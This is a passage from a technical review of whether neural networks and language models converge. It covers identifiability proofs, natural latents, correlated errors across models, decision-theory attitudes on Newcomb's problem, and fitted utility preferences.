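4. If the *M* differences point in independent directions, the equations have a unique solution, *f*′(*x*) = *A f*(*x*), with the same matrix *A* for every input.

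Roeder and colleagues call the requirement in step 4 the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least *M* + 1 possible answers. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand coordinates. A classifier with ten labels can meet it only if its last layer has nine coordinates or fewer.

They also tested whether real networks come close to the ideal case. They trained pairs of small networks to match the top and bottom halves of images. The linear similarity of the two networks' representations rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. The representation always had 64 coordinates, so its width can't explain the rise. Four GPT-2 models of different sizes were also more alike in their last layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer,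 but the proof doesn't strictly apply to these models because they have different widths and make different predictions.

Agreement up to a linear map is weak, because such a map can change distances and nearest neighbours. Among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of 4 moves the second point to (4, 0), so the third becomes the nearest. Two models can therefore satisfy the theorem and still fail tests that compare neighbours or distances. The theorem also does not apply to comparisons between vision and language models, which take different inputs and predict different things.

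Agreement between two models also does not by itself mean that either has recovered the variables that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that Roeder and colleagues relate one learned representation to another, while identifiability usually means recovering those variables. It aims to connect the two for classifiers.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

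Real models never make exactly equal predictions, and nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as close to 0 as you like and still have representations that are far from being linear transformations of each other. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 only when they are identical.

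For example, suppose a classifier's vectors have two coordinates, and its label vectors point north for truck, east for car, south for cat and west for ship. A second classifier swaps the car and cat vectors. In both, each image's vector has length 1 and points towards its correct label. If the label vectors have length 3, both classifiers give a picture of a truck a 91% probability of being a truck, but the first gives car 4.5% and the second gives it 0.2%. If the label vectors have length 9, both give truck 99.98% and car at most about 0.01%, so their predictions are almost identical. But trucks are still opposite cats in one classifier and opposite cars in the other. Linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

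Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models this way. As the length of the label vectors grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. The usual training loss therefore constrains the representation only weakly once a model is confident, because it barely depends on how the model divides the small remaining probability among wrong answers.

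The same swap appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a last layer of only two units. One copy placed the trucks between the cars and the ships, and the other placed them between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the copies was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs, because the copies' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two units also force the ten classes into a ring, which leaves little room to place every class beside those it resembles.

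They also found a measure that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, so a difference between 0.01% and 0.0001% counts as much as one between 10% and 0.1%. If two models are within *ε* of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their last layers is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of units in the layer and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. For a layer with 768 units, the bound is informative only if *ε* is below about 0.0007. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, *ε* had to be below 0.25 and was about 1.55.

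The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of several widths and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. Wider networks were closer to one another on the new measure and had more similar representations, even though the representation had two coordinates at every width. This supports the capacity hypothesis, at least for networks of one design trained on one task.

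*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a representation as nearly identifiable if separate runs agree to within a set error. It proves cases where, beyond this error, the runs can differ only by a rigid movement such as a rotation. Independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions in data, then removes the rotation, leaving only the order and sign of the coordinates undetermined. The paper reports that near-identifiability also holds in existing pretrained models.

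### A perfect result for linear networks

The strongest agreement in any of these proofs is between very simple networks. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a result first published in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). The result concerns deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no other operation in between. Fixed matrices before and after the trained layers stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, which can differ in width and depth, learn to predict the same targets from two versions of the same data, related by an invertible matrix.

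The two networks can both predict well and still have different representations, because each layer's weights can undo an invertible change in the layer before. Most weight settings that minimise the error therefore give different representations.

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, and this method favours some solutions over others that predict equally well. Earlier work found that SGD behaves roughly as if it also penalised large gradients, which are the weight adjustments computed from individual examples. For example, a network with one unit per layer has the output *w*₂*w*₁*x*, and its penalty is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂². If the task requires *w*₁*w*₂ = 6, the weights 1 and 6 give 37, the weights 2 and 3 give 13, and two equal weights of about 2.45 give the minimum of 12. The penalty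 therefore picks one solution, up to a change of sign in both weights, out of infinitely many that predict equally well.

With many units, the penalty depends on the inputs and on the fixed outer matrices as well as the weights. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at the minimum, every hidden layer of one network has the same representation as every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale. None of Huh and colleagues' three causes, including simplicity bias, produces this agreement, because all the competing solutions compute the same function.

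The theorem applies to networks very different from those the hypothesis is about. It requires linear layers, a vanishingly small learning rate and prediction errors that don't depend on the input. It implies the same representation at every layer, while representations in real networks change from layer to layer. It also doesn't predict convergence with scale, because it implies that the representations of any networks wide enough for the task already agree perfectly. Finally, the proof assumes that both networks learn the same targets, and so a shared reality, which image and text models have only in part.

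The result also fails if weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, replaces the effect of SGD. *Neural Thermodynamics* proves that the representation then depends on the fixed outer matrices and on the form of the data, so two networks that differ in these will generally disagree. Most large networks are trained with both SGD-like methods and weight decay, so they fall between these two cases in the theory. In experiments with randomly transformed images of digits, every pair of layers in two six-layer networks became aligned, including when the networks were nonlinear.

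### Repeated runs and different objectives

*From Plato to Aristotle* contains two further theorems, about which kinds of agreement become reliable when researchers repeat training. One of them, about linear autoencoders, seems to contradict the result on weight decay. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another.

As in the deep linear networks, the second matrix can undo any invertible change in the first, so reconstruction alone doesn't fix the representation. Shi and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no random batches, the difference in size between the two matrices never changes. An imbalance of *λ* at the start leaves a squared stretch of

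$$f(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}$$

in the final representation. An imbalance of 0 gives 1, an imbalance of 3 gives 3.30, and an imbalance of −3 gives 0.30. If a network starts with imbalances of 3 in one direction and −3 in another, its representation ends up 3.3 times as wide in the first direction as in the second, relative to a balanced network. The random start decides this, so two runs almost never reach a CKA of 1, however much data they see.

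Weight decay removes the imbalance. In simulations without it, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances at any finite amount of data. With it, agreement on all three was reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. The two theorems on weight decay are compatible. In Shi and colleagues' model, both runs have the same design and the same kind of data, and weight decay erases the effect of the random start, whereas the deep linear networks have different surroundings, and weight decay does not remove the effect of those differences.

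Real networks followed the theorem only partly. On CIFAR-5m, a larger collection of CIFAR-like images, all 96 pairs of runs with weight decay agreed on both distances and neighbours when trained on 250,000 images. But all 96 pairs trained without weight decay also agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably.

The other theorem concerns two contrastive learners that see the same finite world but have different objectives. One uses InfoNCE, the objective in which the network picks the true partner from several candidates. The other uses the spectral contrastive loss, which leads to similarities based on how many times more often than chance two things occur together, without taking the logarithm. If *D* is a squared distance in the first learner's ideal representation, the second learner's is

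$$D' = 2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where *t* is a constant called the temperature. With *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order of the distances is the same, but a ratio of 4 has shrunk to 2.2. With enough data, the two learners therefore agree on every neighbour while their CKA stays below 1.

The Aristotelian hypothesis describes this pattern. Gröger and colleagues had already observed that different objectives and designs can change the scale of distances while preserving the order of neighbours, and the theorem proves this for these two objectives in a simplified world. It also shows that the PMI endpoint depends on the objective, even when every observation is one-to-one.

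The evidence that this happens in practice is poor. In the simulated world, the two learners needed about 17 billion examples to agree on the order of all distances among eight inputs. On CIFAR-5m, with 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even about which inputs were neighbours. An order-preserving transformation removed only 15% of the mismatch left by a linear one, compared with 100% under the exact relation in the theorem. The corresponding figure for pretrained vision and language models was also small, so different objectives can't be the main reason those models disagree about distances.

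### Natural abstractions

The theorems above concern particular training methods. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general reason for agreement, the natural abstraction hypothesis. His hypothesis is that most systems affect distant parts of the world only through a small amount of information, and that many different learners, including humans, will settle on that information as their summary of the system. For example, the positions of the molecules in a tank of gas hardly matter to someone across the room, but the temperature and pressure do.

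Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Take two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a summary variable. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the summary, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the summary from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

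Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the first and second 500 flips. The bias approximately meets both conditions. Once you know it, the first half doesn't help you predict the second. You can also estimate the bias fairly well from either half alone, since the share of heads in 500 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.7 is typically within 0.02 of 0.7.

Suppose one learner uses a natural latent *R* and another uses a summary *S* that meets only the mediation condition. Then *S* determines *R*. By redundancy, *R* is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. Since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *S*, *R* must be independent of itself given *S*, which is possible only if *S* leaves no uncertainty about *R*. Any learner whose summary accounts for the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ must therefore include *R*, and a learner that stores nothing unnecessary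 will store only *R*. Wentworth and Lorell show in *Natural Latents* (2025) that the conclusion holds approximately when the conditions do.

Many systems have no natural latent. For example, if two coins land the same way 90% of the time, neither determines anything about the other with certainty, so only a constant meets the redundancy condition, and a constant doesn't account for the correlation. Photographs and captions may be closer to this case than to the repeated flips, because each contains information that the other lacks. The theorem also assumes that both learners assign the same probabilities to everything they observe, which even ideal learners need not do if they start from different assumptions. Finally, it determines only what information the summary contains, so two learners could store the same bias in ways that give completely different distances between inputs.

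In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier theorems and argued that they did not support the hypothesis's main claim, that a wide range of learners actually use these summaries. They also objected that important results held only in exact cases or infinite limits, and that there were few experiments. The later work on natural latents answers much of the objection about approximation, but not the main one, because nobody has proved that training a neural network produces a summary that meets either condition.

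### What each result fixes

The table lists what each proof fixes, what it leaves free, and one assumption that ordinary training violates.

| Result | What it fixes | Up to what | Assumption that real training violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI endpoint (Huh and colleagues) | All distances, in every modality | Rotation, reflection or shift | Each event has exactly one observation in each modality |
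| Equal predictions (Roeder and colleagues) | The last layer | Any invertible linear map | Two models give exactly the same probabilities |
| Nearly equal predictions (Nielsen and colleagues) | The last layer, approximately | A rotation and a rescaling of each coordinate, after a linear map set by the label vectors | The models agree closely even on very unlikely answers |
| Deep linear networks (Ziyin and Chuang) | Every hidden layer | Rotation and overall scale | Layers are linear, and there is no weight decay |
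| Autoencoder with weight decay (*From Plato to Aristotle*) | All distances across repeated runs | Rotation | Both matrices are linear, and training reaches the exact minimum |
| Two contrastive objectives (*From Plato to Aristotle*) | The order of all distances | A stretch that preserves order | The world is finite, and the data are practically unlimited |
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | The content of a summary | Any relabelling of its values | Both learners assign the same probabilities to all observations |

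## Whether language models that represent problems alike answer them alike

Roeder and colleagues proved that two models that always give the same probabilities must have related last layers. But two models could arrange a set of questions identically in their internal representations and still answer them differently, because the layers that follow could differ. Researchers can check how often this happens by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their representations and their answers.

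### Agreement on the question, less on the answer

*Convergence Without Understanding* compares 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. Most of the analysis covers the 14 models with up to 14 billion weights, which form 91 pairs. The paper uses the other two, with 70 and 72 billion weights, to check whether scale affects the results.

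For each problem, the researchers recorded every layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. They split each model at the first layer where a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, could predict better than chance whether the model would get the problem right. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but differ in how they get from that encoding to an answer.

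The drop is large, but it may not reflect a difference in reasoning. The last layers prepare the next token, and two models that will give the same answer can begin it with different words. The comparison also misses any reasoning that a model writes out, because that text comes after the recorded vectors. A separate analysis in the same study found an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

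The models' representations were also more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved (0.901 and 0.839 with the two largest models included). This is unexpected if models succeed because they share an accurate picture of the world, since their representations should then be most alike on the problems they solve. The study's explanation is that attention spreads more evenly over the text on hard problems, so every model mixes the words in much the same generic way. The correlation between the spread of attention and difficulty was moderate, at 0.41 to 0.48 in six models.

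The pattern does not hold on every benchmark. The gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 on ARC and 0.084 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.007 on HellaSwag, and on GSM8K it reversed to −0.122. The researchers suggest that mathematics allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to solve problems in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, though it fits the findings on modular addition.

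The study also found that CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906), and highest where both models were wrong (0.959). Similar representations therefore don't guarantee similar answers. The size of the difference in CKA is uncertain, because the groups of problems differ in size and the chance level of CKA rises as the number of inputs falls. The study did not test whether pairs of models with more similar representations also agree more often.

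A last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The researchers infer that shared information about correctness plays little part in producing answers. But a direction can indicate likely success without helping the model find the answer.

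### Why untrained networks agreed more

Randomly initialized copies of the 14 models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The study concludes that the shared transformer design makes models alike and that training makes them less alike. But the result could instead reflect a flaw in CKA, which can be high for unrelated models.

Two baselines can separate these explanations. Shuffled inputs, as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, show how much similarity the score produces by chance. Untrained models given matched inputs show how much similarity comes from the inputs and the models' design. If untrained models also scored about 0.86 on shuffled problems, the figure would be an artefact, but if they scored near zero on shuffled problems, they would really arrange the problems alike.

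The study reports no shuffled CKA, but other evidence suggests that the representations agree beyond chance. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, chance would produce a CKA of 0.864 on 800 problems only if each layer spread them evenly along about 690 directions, which is unlikely for texts that share a format and most of their common words. Neighbour overlap, which would be about 0.01 by chance, was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435).

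Untrained networks can have similar representations because random layers still preserve similarities between their inputs. Almost any transformer will give similar vectors to two problems of similar length that share many words. This similarity is real but trivial, and it raises CKA scores a lot if length or format accounts for most of the variation. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would therefore be misleading, because training may have replaced similarity based on wording with similarity based on meaning. Comparing problems of the same length and format would help show whether it did.

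### Measuring shared mistakes

Models' answers can be compared without access to their weights, but accurate models agree mostly because they are right. If two models make errors independently, both are right on 81% of questions when each is 90% accurate, and on 25% when each is 50% accurate. Raw agreement therefore rises with capability even if the models have nothing in common except correct answers.

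Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with a score called CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$. On questions with *m* options it is

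$$a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

Suppose two models agree on 90% of ten-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.811 and CAPA is 0.47. If both are 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.278 and CAPA is 0.86, because the models must share many mistakes.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models. A non-transformer architecture did not seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

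Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

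They then estimated which factors go with higher agreement. On HELM, raising both models' accuracy from the average to one standard deviation above it went with an increase of about 0.135 in the agreement rate, and having the same developer went with an increase of 0.022. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was 0.050 for accuracy, 0.066 for a shared developer and 0.076 for a shared architecture. More accurate models agreed more in both collections, but the strength of this relationship varied.

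Both studies calculate chance agreement as if mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, which is unrealistic. If one wrong option on a four-option question attracts 75% of mistakes and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that err independently will agree on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost the HELM figure. Tempting options could also produce part of the trend with accuracy, since the questions that strong models still miss may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options.

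Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for wrong options that attract all the models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide by chance, so these options raise the baseline. Across ten benchmarks, mistakes still coincided more often than the baseline predicts. The correction can understate how much two models' mistakes are related, because it hides any mistake that all the models share. It can also overstate this, because it assumes that the two models' errors fall on questions independently, so two models that only find the same questions hard will score above chance.

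They also measured how much two models' writing has in common by compressing their responses to unrelated prompts, since texts with shared patterns take less space when compressed together. Pairs with more shared patterns made more of the same mistakes, even when capability and similarity of meaning were equal. The rank correlation between distance in writing and shared mistakes was modest (−0.22) but negative on all ten benchmarks. Shared mistakes seem to go together with shared writing habits, which models could acquire from common training data.

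### Errors of newer models

In the closest 2026 counterpart to the capability trend, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, language models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Similarly capable models therefore share errors even when different companies build them, but the experiment does not identify the cause. Six judges with an average correlation of 0.44 provide only about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones.

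Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, likewise found that changing provider does little to reduce shared errors. Among 15 current models, errors on a mix of easier benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicts less than half that rate. However, 17 is a small count, and a wrong answer key would also make every model miss a problem.

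When several models make the same mistake, others may still answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that answered correctly were often outvoted.

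*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unexpected event happens, every forecaster who thought it unlikely errs in the same direction. The human figures also come from different questions.

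Strong models can share many errors and still disagree often, which may explain why *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that models with more than 60% accuracy give different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and interprets this as a sign that they reason differently. Two models that are each 80% accurate and err independently would differ on about 36% of ten-option questions, so most of the reported range is below what independent errors would produce at that accuracy.

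Agreement between models also seems to rise slowly on tasks with no answer key. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from different developers rated how clearly company managers spoke. The correlation between their ratings rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with newer models, but the ratings came no closer to matching an established measure of evasive language.

### One box or two

Models that agree about facts may still use different rules for making choices. Newcomb's problem is a standard case in decision theory on which experts disagree. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the usual version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted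 that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. The prediction has already been made, so your choice can't change the contents, and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has $11,000. EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus, and argues for taking both.

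Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of questions about such problems in 2024. Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 attitude questions without them. A capability question might ask what CDT recommends in a situation, while an attitude question asks what one should do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a typical attitude question, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. EDT favours cooperation because the copy will probably make the same choice.

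Oesterheld and colleagues found that attitudes varied considerably between models, and that models with higher capability scores favoured evidential decision theory (EDT) more. Overall capability still predicted a model's attitude after the researchers accounted for how well it understood the scenario, which suggests that stronger models aren't just better at expressing a leaning that all models have.

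Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues have since repeated their comparison with newer models in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), and found a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and favouring EDT. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but 0.55 among OpenAI's, which suggests that developers' training choices matter as well as capability. Capability also rises with release date, so other changes over the same years could explain the trend. Future tests will need harder questions, because Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the capability questions correctly.

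The EDT label also covers other theories that recommend taking one box, since the benchmark mostly doesn't distinguish them from EDT. When asked directly, recent models tend to name one of those theories instead.

Tests outside the benchmark also find that models favour EDT, but they raise doubts about whether the models are following a rule. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, gave 64 problems to 15 models and found 84% support for EDT on average. The models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT but 48.7% on questions about CDT, so some may favour EDT partly because they apply CDT badly. In informal tests, jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* found that models cooperated with a copy of themselves less often than they chose one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have a similar structure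 and a model that followed EDT consistently would do both.

### Shared data as a rival explanation

The Platonic hypothesis attributes agreement between models to the world they all learn from. This can explain why models share correct answers, but not why they share mistakes, since an accurate picture of the world would not contain them. Shared mistakes must come from something else, such as misleading questions, similar model designs, or the same errors in the training text. Models may also be related in ways their developers have not disclosed. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

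Training text could equally explain the attitudes to Newcomb's problem. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test in which the models answered unanimously, suggests that they may have absorbed the view common among people who discuss decision theory online. Further training can also shift the attitude. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, rewarding each response for beating its group's average, a reward that favours defection. Afterwards, 24 of the 130 DTBench attitude answers had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two the other way.

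The evidence that language models are alike is therefore strongest for how they take in a problem and for the mistakes they make. It is weaker for the steps between problem and answer, where the main study measured only one point in the text. The models do tend to favour one box, but this is a pattern in answers to hypothetical questions, and a modest amount of training can partly reverse it. Telling whether the similarities come from shared training data or from convergence would require capable models trained on text that does not overlap, and none of these studies had any.

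## Whether models come to prefer the same things

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) measured which outcomes 23 language models favour and reported that these preferences become more alike as models become more capable. "Preference" here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model wants anything. Language models also share many of their mistakes, and most of those tested take one box in Newcomb's problem, but these results don't show which outcomes they favour.

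### From forced choices to a utility

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked the model which of two states it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picks "A" chooses each option half the time, which counts as indifference.

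The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers started with a random selection and then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had few comparisons so far.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

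where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the figure drops to 69%. Fitting means finding the values of *μ* and *σ*² that best reproduce the observed choices. The 500 fitted means are the language model's utilities.

### Testing whether the choices are coherent

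The fitting procedure gives a utility for every outcome even if the answers are random, so Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the answers fit together. They used three main checks, and larger models did better on all of them:

- **Decisiveness:** how confidently the model picks one outcome, whichever way the question is put.
- **Cycles:** how often the model prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot, but a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.
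- **Prediction:** how often the fitted utilities predict choices that were not used in the fit.

The models also answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities aren't only a product of the A-or-B format, although the models were still only answering questions.

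Later work also finds that models' preferences are coherent, with exceptions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested economists' axioms of rational choice. Nearly all the models gave a definite preference when asked. The weakest result was for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on a third.

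### Similarity against capability

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a vector and compared models by the cosine similarity between their vectors. Pairs of models with high scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities than pairs with low scores. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and found that the spread of the utilities within these groups shrank as the scores rose. They show both trends in charts and describe them as substantial, but they give no average similarity in the text, so it is hard to say how far the convergence goes.

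One proposed explanation for why large models come to prefer similar things is that they train on overlapping data. Their evaluations may converge with scale just as their descriptions of the world do, an idea close to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Part of the trend could simply reflect less noise in the measurements. Weak models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities are noisier, which lowers the similarity between any two models. Suppose two models have identical preferences, and each model's fitted utilities correlate at 0.7 with those preferences. If the errors are independent, the two sets of fitted utilities will correlate at only 0.49. If the fit improves to 0.95, that correlation rises to 0.90, although the preferences have not changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with scale, so similarity would rise somewhat even without convergence.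 Dividing each similarity by the similarity between repeated measurements of the same model would help separate this effect from convergence.

How similar two models' preferences appear also depends on which outcomes they are asked to compare. Any model trained to be a helpful assistant will probably rank falling poverty above an asteroid strike. If such pairs account for most of the variation, two models can have very similar utilities and still disagree about everything contentious. CKA has the same weakness when a few directions dominate a representation.

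### Wording, order and setting

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the way researchers ask about preferences often creates the preferences they measure. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

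They also re-examined a well-known result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had obtained this exchange rate by fitting a curve for each country,

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

where *N* is the number of lives saved, and finding the numbers that gave equal utility. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

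This is a serious objection to the exchange rates, but a weaker one to the method as a whole. Khan and colleagues tested only one model and averaged its ratings instead of fitting exchange rates. GPT-4o may also have learned to answer "no preference" to questions about nationality, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the same model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

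*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the preferences models state in answer to abstract questions with their choices in concrete scenarios, and finds that allowing neutral answers can either raise or lower the correlation between the two. Allowing them in the abstract questions removed weak preferences, and the remaining ones predicted forced choices in the scenarios much better. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios, many models answered "depends" or "equal preference" almost every time, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

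Mazeika and colleagues had tested for some effects of wording. They translated the questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing, spelling and option labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. They also argue that a model that always picks "A" is expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports extreme label bias in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B even when the two options were identical. This is consistent with their argument, since a model should be indifferent between identical options. But these two models also violated the independence axiom most, so label bias may distort other choices too.

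None of those checks changed the task the model was doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held, but the order within categories often changed. Exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

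The two findings are compatible because the exchange rate depends exponentially on utility. With the logarithmic curve above, a shift of 0.9*a* in utility changes an exchange rate by a factor of about 2.5. Small changes in utility that leave most of the ranking intact can therefore greatly change how many lives in one group count as equal to one life in another.

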